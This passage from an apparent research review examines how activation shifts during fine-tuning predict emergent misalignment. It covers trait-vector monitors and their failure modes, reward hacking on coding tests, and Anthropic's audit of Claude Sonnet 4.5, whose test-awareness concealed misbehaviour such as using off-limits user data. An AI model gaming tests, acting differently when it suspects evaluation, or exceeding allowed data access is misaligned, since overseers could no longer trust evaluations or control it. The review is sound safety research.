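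## Predicting behavior from internal shifts during training

The toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but Wang and colleagues had chosen it using those same misaligned models. Prediction is a harder test because the measure has to work on training runs that weren't used to choose it. Nghiem and colleagues ran such a test on 84 LoRA runs, using projection shifts along seven trait vectors to detect when a model had become broadly misaligned.

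### The seven-trait monitor

The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples per run, and examined 13 checkpoints from each run, spaced 10 training steps apart. At each checkpoint, they measured the seven length-adjusted projection shifts on 115 neutral prompts, always using the starting model's vectors.

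In the behavior test, each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions once, and GPT-4o graded the replies. A checkpoint was labeled dangerous if more than 6% of its replies were misaligned, not counting refusals, computer code and incoherent text. If all 72 replies count, the label changes from safe to dangerous at the fifth misaligned reply. A checkpoint whose true rate is close to 6% could therefore get either label by chance.

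For each model, a separate random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the misalignment rate from the seven shifts at the same checkpoint. The forests were trained on runs from four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, math problems, and a mostly harmless mixture with some replies that comply with harmful requests. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%. The test runs used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. No model trained on the number sequences crossed the threshold, so those 12 runs served as harmless controls.

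Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. It measures only the ranking, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many dangerous checkpoints if its alarm threshold is too high.

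The low false-alarm rate depends partly on using a random forest. Gradient boosting, another tree-based method, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but had a false-alarm rate of 11.6%, and a linear fit did worse on both measures. In cross-validation on the first four datasets, all three methods had balanced accuracies between 70.5% and 71.7%, which gave little reason to prefer one.

The test data also resembled some of the data used to build the monitor, since both included bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the monitor without any advice datasets, adding the number sequences and a dataset of stories that endorse reckless sports. It then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they removed the sports stories too, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models. The data left for building the monitor included only three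 dangerous checkpoints across those three models. The monitor can therefore generalize to a new subject, but it needs enough examples of dangerous checkpoints.

### Comparison with simpler measures

Nghiem and colleagues tested several other internal measures on the same task. For each alternative except the "evil" vector, the table shows the fitting method that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

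| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait shifts | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Shift along one "evil" vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

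The choice of directions matters. A random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used vectors for seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

The monitor doesn't need all seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the first four datasets to decide which to drop. Honesty was the last trait left, and the monitor missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints using it alone. Rankings of the traits by usefulness also showed almost no agreement between models. A shift along the honesty vector can therefore be a good warning sign without showing that the model has become dishonest in particular.

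The rotation of a single behavior's vector seems to predict much less. Across 20 public fine-tuned models, Han and Takahashi found only a weak association between the rotation of the refusal direction and the drop in the model's combined safety and ability score.

### Whether the SAE had a fair test

The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. It had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, whereas SAEs normally have many more features than the activation has dimensions. It was trained for a few seconds on a small sample. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all 115 prompts before encoding them, which can erase features that fire on only a few prompts. Finally, the fitting method had 256 inputs but only 156 checkpoints per model to learn from, while the trait monitor had seven inputs.

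Even this small SAE carried a useful signal. With gradient boosting, its AUROC was 0.975, the highest of any alternative to the trait vectors. It usually ranked dangerous checkpoints above the others, but it missed 41.9% of them because its estimates fell below the 6% threshold. A lower threshold might have caught many of these.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports much better results with SAEs on a different task, detecting whether someone has mixed harmful examples into the training data. The method takes the difference between the starting and fine-tuned models' activations, passes it through an SAE trained on the starting model, removes features that mostly reflect writing style, and measures the size of what remains. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, it separated clean from contaminated fine-tunes with an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the examples were harmful. With LoRA at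 rank 4, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86, so the method may be less useful for the kind of training that Nghiem and colleagues monitored.

The perfect score may also partly reflect some other difference between the clean and contaminated runs. The gap between the two groups was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% harmful data and 3.67 at 20%, but a score that responds to harmful content should grow much more when there is 20 times as much of it. However, mixing in harmless persona data or random tokens at the same rates did not raise the score.

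### When harmless training moves the model too

Nghiem and colleagues also varied the replies while keeping the prompts the same. For each set of 1,000 prompts from the sports dataset, they trained one copy of each model on the original reckless replies and another on safety-conscious replies written by GPT-4o. The final misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% for the copies trained on reckless replies and at most 0.5% for those trained on safe ones.

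Training on the safe replies shifted the seven traits 72% as far as training on the reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. But the monitor estimated misalignment rates for the safe versions that were only 21% of those for the reckless versions in Llama and 39% in Qwen, so the pattern of shifts across the traits contains information that the total distance does not. Across all checkpoints in these runs, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and falsely flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

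Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, independently used the same public code. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share of harmful answers. Below, "full shift" means the difference between a model trained only on harmful answers and one trained only on correct answers. "Behavior" means the increase in self-interested answers, such as accepting more resources than a task needs, with Qwen's reasoning switched off.

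| Model and share of harmful answers | Power-seeking projection, share of full shift | Behavior, share of full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Qwen, 50% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen, 75% | 71% | 71% |
| Llama, 75% | 94% | 61% |

In Qwen, the internal measure and the behavior rose together. Kaplan says they also agreed in Llama, with both near their full shift at 75% harmful answers, but the behavior had made only 61% of its full shift at that point.

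Training Qwen on correct answers moved its power-seeking projection about twice as far as then replacing those answers with harmful ones did, but the model trained on correct answers did not become more self-interested. Kaplan calls the internal measures "sensitive but not specific" and concludes that they need a matched harmless fine-tune for comparison. The measures also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits between two training runs on the same data with different seeds, while changing the test prompts made a difference of only 1% to 3%.

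Long training also causes false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned their four models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis of trait change flagged about 69% of the checkpoints from these runs. They then added a long harmless run to the data used to build the monitor and took the step number into account. False alarms fell to zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. This version used only the main axis. Versions that used all seven traits were less reliable, and one flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

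Factors other than the content of the training data could also produce a detectable pattern. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and found limited evidence that it has stable internal signatures. The paper recommends controlling for factors such as reply length. The matched sports runs control for the prompts, but the replies could still differ in ways other than their attitude to risk.

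### What an alarm means when danger is rare

In the main test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct. Dangerous checkpoints would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use. If $b$ is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}.$$

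If 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous, a set of 10,000 contains 100 dangerous ones. The monitor would flag about 98 of these, along with about 197 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 98 of its 295 alarms, or about one in three, would be correct. With the single "evil" vector, about one alarm in 27 would be correct.

The estimate of one in three is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so anywhere from 18% to 71% of alarms could be correct. All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later crossed the danger threshold, and none from the 12 harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate for entirely harmless training could be lower than 2%. But 12 runs is a small sample. Even if 22% of harmless runs raised an alarm, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 12. All 12 runs also used the same kind of number data.

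A monitor is still useful when only one in three of its alarms is correct, if each alarm only leads to a behavioral test. In the example, a developer would test 295 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and miss about two dangerous ones. However, Nghiem and colleagues tested the behavior of 156 checkpoints per model to build the monitor, so it reduces the total number of behavioral tests only after about 12 more runs of the same length.

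### How much warning the monitor gives

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero. Llama's average lead on financial advice was 10 steps, which is only one checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a way to screen checkpoints with little compute rather than as a consistent advance warning.

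This result is unsurprising, because the random forest learned to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. A perfect estimate would trigger the alarm exactly when the rate crosses the threshold. A fairer test of whether internal shifts come first would train the forest to predict the rate several checkpoints later.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report internal changes well before sustained cheating in reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with tests that it could cheat. Sustained cheating, meaning cheating in at least 25% of solutions in two successive evaluations, began at about step 164. They also tracked projections onto three vectors. The signal for judging whether a solution is correct emerged at about step 22, the signal for predicting whether the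 tests will accept it at about step 43, and the signal for finding a way to exploit the tests at about step 96.

However, Beigi and colleagues extracted those vectors from the model at step 200, when it was already cheating, so nobody could have used them to warn of cheating during that run. Applying vectors from a finished run to a new one would test whether they can predict it. The earliest signal is also a poor warning of cheating in particular, since an honest programmer needs to judge correctness too.

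Their direct evidence of forecasting came from the model's answers rather than its activations. They asked each checkpoint whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that often showed all three abilities cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that rarely did. *SimHack* (2026) also forecasts cheating from behavior alone, using a dataset of 325 reinforcement learning runs. Its predictions for a new training recipe were more accurate than those based on five real runs of that recipe. Early warning may therefore not require access to a model's internals.

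*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses SAE features to detect cheating while a model is writing its reply. It tests the monitor on fine-tuned models that were not used to train it, but it doesn't forecast when a training run will go wrong.

### When the training setup changes

Small changes to the setup can make the monitor much less reliable. When GPT-4.1 reworded the system messages used to extract the trait vectors, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, even after Nghiem and colleagues refitted the monitor. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.984, so the miss rate rose mainly because the 6% threshold no longer suited the estimates.

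Full fine-tuning caused a similar problem. Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor built from LoRA runs to 36 runs that updated all the weights of the same four models. The monitor raised no false alarms but missed 83 of 382 dangerous checkpoints (21.7%), with an AUROC of 0.931. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but they found that threshold using the test results. The misses may be partly due to speed, since the shift along the main axis leveled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 under LoRA.

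In runs on harmful advice, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced seven-trait shifts in similar directions, with cosines of 0.91 or more. The directions differed, however, when *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code with both methods. LoRA moved the model toward a misalignment direction and made it broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning moved it away from that direction and did not. The internal shifts matched the behavior there, but on a second set of prompts the shift under full fine-tuning changed sign and was also toward misalignment, though smaller than the shift under LoRA.

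Results on new models were even less predictable. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from the four smaller models and applied it to two models with 14 billion parameters. It flagged every dangerous checkpoint on Phi-4, with 7.4% false alarms, but missed all 55 on Qwen2.5 14B. A linear fit, the weakest method in the main test, did better on Qwen, missing 34.5%. Refitting the random forest on Qwen2.5 14B's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%, but this requires repeating the initial work for the new model.

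The monitor never raised an alarm, at any threshold, on models that were already misaligned when the monitored training began. This may be because it measures how far a model moves from its starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned can stay misaligned without moving far. Recalibrating the monitor on misaligned starting models didn't solve the problem. With the threshold for both danger and alarms set at 5%, 10% or 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones. At 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and had 10% false alarms, but that threshold counts a model that misbehaves in a fifth of its replies as safe.

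## Cases in which internal measures and behavior disagree

The trait monitor's failure on already misaligned models is one kind of mismatch between internal measures and behavior, and others occur in ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without changing an internal measure, or change its activations without changing its test scores. The problem could be in the measure, the behavioral test or the assumed link between them.

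### Behavior that changed while the measure stayed flat

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues wrote a steering direction permanently into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. In one condition, the direction stood for brevity. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

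$$W_{\text{edited}}=W+a\,d\,d^{\top}W.$$

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along $d$ by $1+a$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Glass and colleagues tuned the strength $a$ layer by layer, so that replies became shorter with as little effect as possible on responses to unrelated prompts.

They measured the average length of replies to 300 questions that came with a request for a brief answer. In the model SOLAR 10.7B, the average was 126.5 tokens before the edit, 72.1 after it, and 128.2 after supervised fine-tuning. The model's replies were back to their original length, but the edit was still in the weights. To check this, the researchers computed how far fine-tuning had restored the original strength along $d$:

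$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means the edit is intact, and a $\rho$ of 1 means the original strength has returned. In the supervised brevity runs, $\rho$ never exceeded 0.001. It averaged 0.004 across all 20 runs, which covered two behaviors (brevity and refusal) and two kinds of training. The edit weakened refusal, and supervised fine-tuning restored much of it, again with almost no change to the edit.

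The edit's survival in the weights also did not predict which models would stay brief. After the same supervised training, three Llama models kept their short replies, while Qwen3 14B lost most of the effect. All five models were still brief after reinforcement learning.

Glass and colleagues infer that fine-tuning restored the old behavior by some other route. That may be right, but $\rho$ was almost certain to be small because the weight updates were small. In the supervised refusal runs, the whole update along $d$ averaged only about 2% of the length of the original weights' pattern along $d$. Where the edit had removed that pattern completely, even an update pointing straight back would have restored only about 2% of it. Small changes spread over many matrices can still alter behavior greatly.

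The ratio $\rho$ also describes weights, not activations. For one token, a matrix $W$ with input $z$ writes $d^{\top}Wz$ along $d$. If fine-tuning changes $z$, the activation's projection onto $d$ can return to its old value even though $W$ barely changes. Measuring the shift in projection might therefore have revealed a change that $\rho$ did not.

The brevity result also lacks a control. The researchers fine-tuned unedited models to check refusal under supervised training and brevity under reinforcement learning, but not brevity under supervised training. Suppose supervised training adds about 55 tokens to SOLAR's replies with or without the edit. The edited model would go from 72 tokens to 127, which would look like a full recovery even though the edit was still shortening replies by 54 tokens. Subtracting the edit from the fine-tuned weights would settle whether it still has an effect.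 Much longer replies would mean that it does, and replies of about the same length would mean that fine-tuning had neutralized it.

When an internal measure stays flat during fine-tuning, the result is more informative if there is evidence that the measure could have changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model during reinforcement learning. The model's first-try accuracy on grade-school math rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over this period. At each checkpoint, Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained linear probes to detect them from the activations. For the main type of error, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. To check whether the method could detect changes from training, they also used it to distinguish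 early checkpoints from late ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance at the intermediate steps.

This control shows that the method can detect an effect of training, but not that the error probes would have registered an improvement in the model's own ability to detect errors. Bangera and Gupta trained new probes for every checkpoint, so the scores measure whether the activations contain information about errors, not how much the model uses it. When they repeated the experiment with more training examples for the probes, the best layer averaged 0.983, which left little room for improvement. Their first checkpoint also came 200 steps into training, so they would have missed any earlier change.

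Researchers can also miss a change because of the tokens they choose to measure. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On summaries of textbook chapters, probes separated the two groups with a $d'$ (the separation index from the discussion of steering vectors) of at least 2.36 in every model, but the models' own answers separated them far less well. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, supervised fine-tuning lowered the $d'$ of the answers from 0.43 to −0.04. Laubrock then copied layer-16 activations from the pretrained model into the fine-tuned one, at selected tokens only.

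| Activations copied from the pretrained model | $d'$ of the fine-tuned model's answers |
|---|---|
| None | −0.04 |
| Tokens of the text | −0.11 |
| Tokens of the question after the text | 0.41 |

Copying the activations from the question brought the fine-tuned model almost back to the pretrained model's level, while copying those from the text did not help. Comparing the two models only on the text's tokens at that layer would therefore have missed the relevant change. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the text's tokens did carry part of the difference.

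Training can also improve a model's answers without adding information. Laubrock tested whether models could judge negated statements as true or false. Probes classified the statements almost perfectly in every model, even though several pretrained models answered badly. Later training greatly improved those models' answers, but comparing probe accuracy before and after would have shown almost no change.

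### Activations that changed while behavior scores stayed flat

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models on helpful replies, harmless replies or a mixture. They treated the activations at the last token of each of 250 prompts as a cloud of points and measured the cloud's shape with persistent homology. This method joins all points within a given distance of each other, then increases the distance and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Comparing the records from successive checkpoints shows how much the shape has changed.

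In all four models, the shape changed fastest early in training. The three pretrained models kept a refusal rate of about 2–3% on harmful prompts throughout, which the researchers treat as noise. In Phi-3 mini, which had already had instruction training, the rate rose to between 8% and 40%.

The refusal test could easily have missed a modest change. It limited replies to 64 tokens and used only 60 prompts, so a rate of 2–3% means one or two refusals. If a model's true refusal rate had tripled from 2% to 6%, there would still have been about a 29% chance of seeing two or fewer refusals.

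Malhotra and colleagues also compared the probabilities that successive checkpoints gave to each possible next token, which is a finer measure of output than the refusal count. In the three models for which they report the timing, the change in these probabilities peaked at the same checkpoint as the change in shape or at the next one, five steps later. The fine-tuning was therefore affecting what these models were likely to write, but the refusal count did not capture this effect.

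There is also little reason to think the early change in shape had much to do with refusal. When the researchers repeated the early part of training with three seeds on each of the three pretrained models, they could not distinguish training on helpful replies from training on harmless ones by the cloud's shape. The GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on coding tests is a clearer example of a meaningful internal change while a score stayed the same, since the activation of its toxic persona feature rose and other tests did find misbehavior.

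### A threshold between projection and behavior

Even a relevant internal change may have no visible effect if the model is far from the point where the behavior starts to appear. Suppose the probability of a behavior is a logistic function of $x$, the projection onto its steering vector:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}.$$

The slope $k$ sets how steeply the probability rises, and the midpoint $m$ is the projection at which the behavior appears half the time. The probabilities below are for a slope of 2.

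| Projection $x$ | Midpoint $m$ | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 5 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 88% |

A move from 0 to 2 leaves the probability of the behavior below 0.3%, while a move from 4 to 6 raises it from 12% to 88%. A researcher who sampled 100 replies after the first move would have a 78% chance of seeing no instance of the behavior. However, both moves multiply the odds, $P/(1-P)$, by about 55. Computing the probability of particular replies from the model's logits could reveal the first move even when counting replies does not.

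The last row shows the opposite mismatch. If fine-tuning leaves the projection at 4 but lowers the midpoint from 5 to 3, the behavior rises from 12% to 88%. A similar change may explain why the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found affected the reasoning model but not the pretrained one.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. When they steered real language models and had another model judge the sampled replies, the results mostly followed such a curve, except in some cases where strong steering produced broken text. They also note that a concept's token probabilities can change while the concept remains too rare to show up in samples.

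Their experiments steer one fixed model at many strengths, so they trace a single curve. Fine-tuning can both move a model along its curve and change the curve itself, but a projection shift measures only the movement along the curve.

### Directions that did not match the behaviors

An internal change can also be large and easy to detect but have the wrong structure. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared 24 copies of pretrained Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait. For each copy, they measured the average change in activations at layer 31 on 50 neutral prompts. The 276 pairwise cosines between these changes were all positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. One shared "fine-tuned" axis accounted for about 52% of the length of each change.

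A shared axis of that size can make unrelated traits look related. If two changes each have 52% of their length along it and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is $0.52^2$, or about 0.27. But the axis is too small to hide a true opposition, because two changes that were exact opposites apart from the shared part would still have a cosine of about 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. The researchers found no negative values.

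They also removed the axis and examined pairs of traits that should be opposites according to their behavioral analysis, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. In activation space, these pairs were no more opposed than random pairs ($p=0.68$). The behavioral analysis had grouped the traits into six factors, and only the empathy factor reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

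The activation experiment used an earlier version of the dataset and an older model than the paper's main experiments, so its results can't be combined directly with the main ones. It also compared different traits. A more direct test would train one model to show more of a trait and another to show less of it, then check whether the two changes were opposed. The neutral prompts may also explain the result, because caring and greed may affect activations differently only when the prompt gives the model something to care about or acquire.

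Removing a shared activation axis from the data could discard a real change in behavior. In their newer experiments, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on replies meant to encourage no particular trait. This training also changed the models' behavior, in a pattern that resembled the average side effects of training on specific traits (a rank correlation of 0.46 across traits and models). For Qwen3.5 9B, those average side effects closely followed the differences between the chat model and its pretrained version. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo some of a model's chat training, though nobody has shown that the shared axis causes this behavioral drift.

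Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance. They fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then compared the layers that changed most with the layers that mattered most for the task. They estimated each connection's importance by approximating how much the answer would change if that connection's contribution came from an input with the relevant words masked. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often were not the layers where attention had changed most.

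Part of this mismatch is expected, because fine-tuning need not change a component that is essential to the task both before and after. The study measured which parts the fine-tuned model needs for the task, but explaining the improvement requires finding which changed parts produced it. A more direct test would copy activations from the starting model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

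### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can operate in the same experiment, so it makes sense to start with the one that is usually easiest to rule out, an insensitive behavioral test. A researcher can calculate the smallest change that the test would probably detect with the available number of replies, as in the refusal example. The researcher can also weakly steer the starting model to produce a known, modest amount of the behavior and check that the test detects it. If it doesn't, an unchanged score after fine-tuning is almost no evidence that the behavior stayed the same.

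The internal measure needs a similar check, because a steering vector that scores badly on Braun's two predictors of reliability may miss a real change in the behavior it is named after. Finding no change along such a vector is therefore weak evidence that the behavior stayed the same.

To test for a threshold, a researcher can steer both models along the same direction at increasing strengths and plot how often the behavior appears. In the logistic example, a starting model with a projection of 0 needs a push of 5 to show the behavior half the time, while a fine-tuned model with a projection of 2 needs a push of only 3. The required push falls by 2, the same amount as the projection shift, which suggests that fine-tuning has moved the model toward the threshold without crossing it. If the required push falls by much more than the projection shift, the later layers have probably also become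 more responsive. If it doesn't fall at all, the shift may have little to do with the behavior, or another change may have canceled its effect.

Internal measures and behavior can also disagree because the prompts are unrepresentative. Suppose a trigger appears in 1% of prompts and raises the projection from 0 to 10 only on those prompts. The average shift across all prompts is only 0.1, but with the same logistic curve the model misbehaves almost every time the trigger appears. Prompts without the trigger would show no shift. The remedy is to measure activations and behavior on the same prompts, look at the distribution of shifts as well as the average, and include the tokens just before the answer. If the mismatch disappears, the original prompts or token positions were probably the cause.

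Checking for generic drift requires more training runs. The matched sports runs showed that training on harmless replies can also shift a model's internals a lot, so the noise floor has to be measured on harmless fine-tunes of similar length and format. A shift below that floor is poor evidence of the behavior being studied. For a larger shift, steering separately with the part shared by all the runs and the part specific to one run can show which part affects behavior.

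Alternative routes are the hardest to establish, because the researcher has to intervene in the fine-tuned model. A good first test is to reset the measured component to its starting value, as in the two-feature example. If the behavior persists, combining layers from the two models can narrow down where it comes from. Laubrock joined the first 8 of the pretrained Apertus model's 32 layers to the fine-tuned model's remaining 24. The combined model's answers had a $d'$ of 0.59, at least as good as the pretrained model's 0.43, so the damage from fine-tuning depended on changes in the early layers.

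Combined models can also behave in ways that neither original does. When Laubrock reversed the arrangement, with 8 fine-tuned layers at the bottom, $d'$ fell to −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Repeating the swap on a task that training hardly affected helps show whether the swap itself is disruptive. On one such task, judging factual statements, the combined models stayed within 0.08 of the range between the two originals. Laubrock cautions that the models were already good at this task, so small disturbances would have mattered less than they did for answers near chance.

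Resetting one component can also fail to reveal its role when the model has a backup. If fine-tuning has strengthened two routes and either one is enough to produce the behavior, resetting just one will leave the behavior unchanged. Removing it requires resetting both.

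## Internal comparisons in the audits of released models

Developers can also use these measures to audit a model before releasing it. This is harder than the experiments with planted changes, where training was short and researchers knew what misbehavior to look for. A new commercial model is trained on many kinds of task, and nobody knows what, if anything, went wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test report released with the model, describes what the company believes was the first such audit of a frontier model.

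### What grew during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, or saved copy, from post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining). The researchers checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots, then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On each of several sets of prompts, they ranked features by how much their average activation had increased. Four of the sets tempt a model to misbehave: general "honeypot" scenarios, and scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Four features related to fakery or AI safety appeared among the ten largest increases, with these ranks:

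| Feature label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot ranks are the most informative because for that set the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. For the other three sets they included the model's replies, so a feature could have risen simply because the model wrote that it was being tested.

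Anthropic concludes that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial. The labels of the four features support this, but the researchers picked those features from lists in which most labels were about other things. The feature that rose most on the financial-crime prompts was labeled as sexual roleplay, and a feature for colons in structured data was in the top six in three of the four sets.

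Two control sets make a general rise in the fakery features on all text unlikely. Features hardly changed on documents from the pretraining data. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but the largest increases were mostly in features for chat formatting. The audit lacks a noise floor from a second training run, which would have required repeating all of post-training.

Some decreases were encouraging. On the honeypot-style tests, two features became less active, one linked to mystical, often harmful AI characters and the other to jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. This is roughly the reverse of the change in the misaligned GPT-4o models, where the toxic persona feature became more active.

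The researchers also compared the models' outputs without using the SAE. If $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the logits of an earlier model and the final one, they sampled text from

$$\ell_1+\alpha(\ell_1-\ell_0),$$

which exaggerates whatever training changed when $\alpha$ is positive. On the honeypots, the exaggerated model called the scenario a test more often, and often sooner. This agrees with the feature comparison, although it measures what the model tends to write and not what it represents.

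### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates came partly from recognizing tests. Anthropic investigated by steering the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. These were the four features in the table, six more features related to fiction, dreams or tests, and four steering vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

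| Test | Replies mentioning a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with suppression | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering along ten random SAE features at the same strength had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the misbehavior didn't come merely from disturbing the model. The control is less suitable for the four contrast vectors, because the researchers had not matched their lengths to those of the features.

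In another test, an AI auditor improvised longer scenarios. Suppressing the fake-content feature or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of worrying behavior more than suppressing random features did. In one scenario, the model trained a classifier on user data marked as off limits while writing that this broke the rules. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the researchers saw no unprompted pursuit of its own goals.

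The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, at a steering strength that the researchers chose to make effects visible without garbling the text, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. With only 100 prompts, it is also too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to show a difference. However, the comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4 kept whatever benefit it got from recognizing tests.

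Anthropic argues that the rise in the fake-content feature is "likely partially responsible" for the improvement on such tests. The steering doesn't establish this, and resetting the feature to its value in the early snapshot would have been a more direct test. The researchers also checked whether natural variation in the features predicted behavior in 1,000 honeypot replies from the early snapshot. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance.

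When the researchers suppressed the same directions, the early snapshot also misbehaved more than the final model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests.

### Tim Hua's comments

Tim Hua, who was running similar experiments in the research program MATS, welcomed the audit but questioned what the fake-content feature does. The feature might make the model suspicious of the user, and the model might then refuse without recognizing a test. The feature's direction wouldn't have to resemble the refusal direction, since a later layer could read the feature's direction and write to the refusal direction. This explanation fits the results fairly well, because much of the added misbehavior was compliance with harmful instructions.

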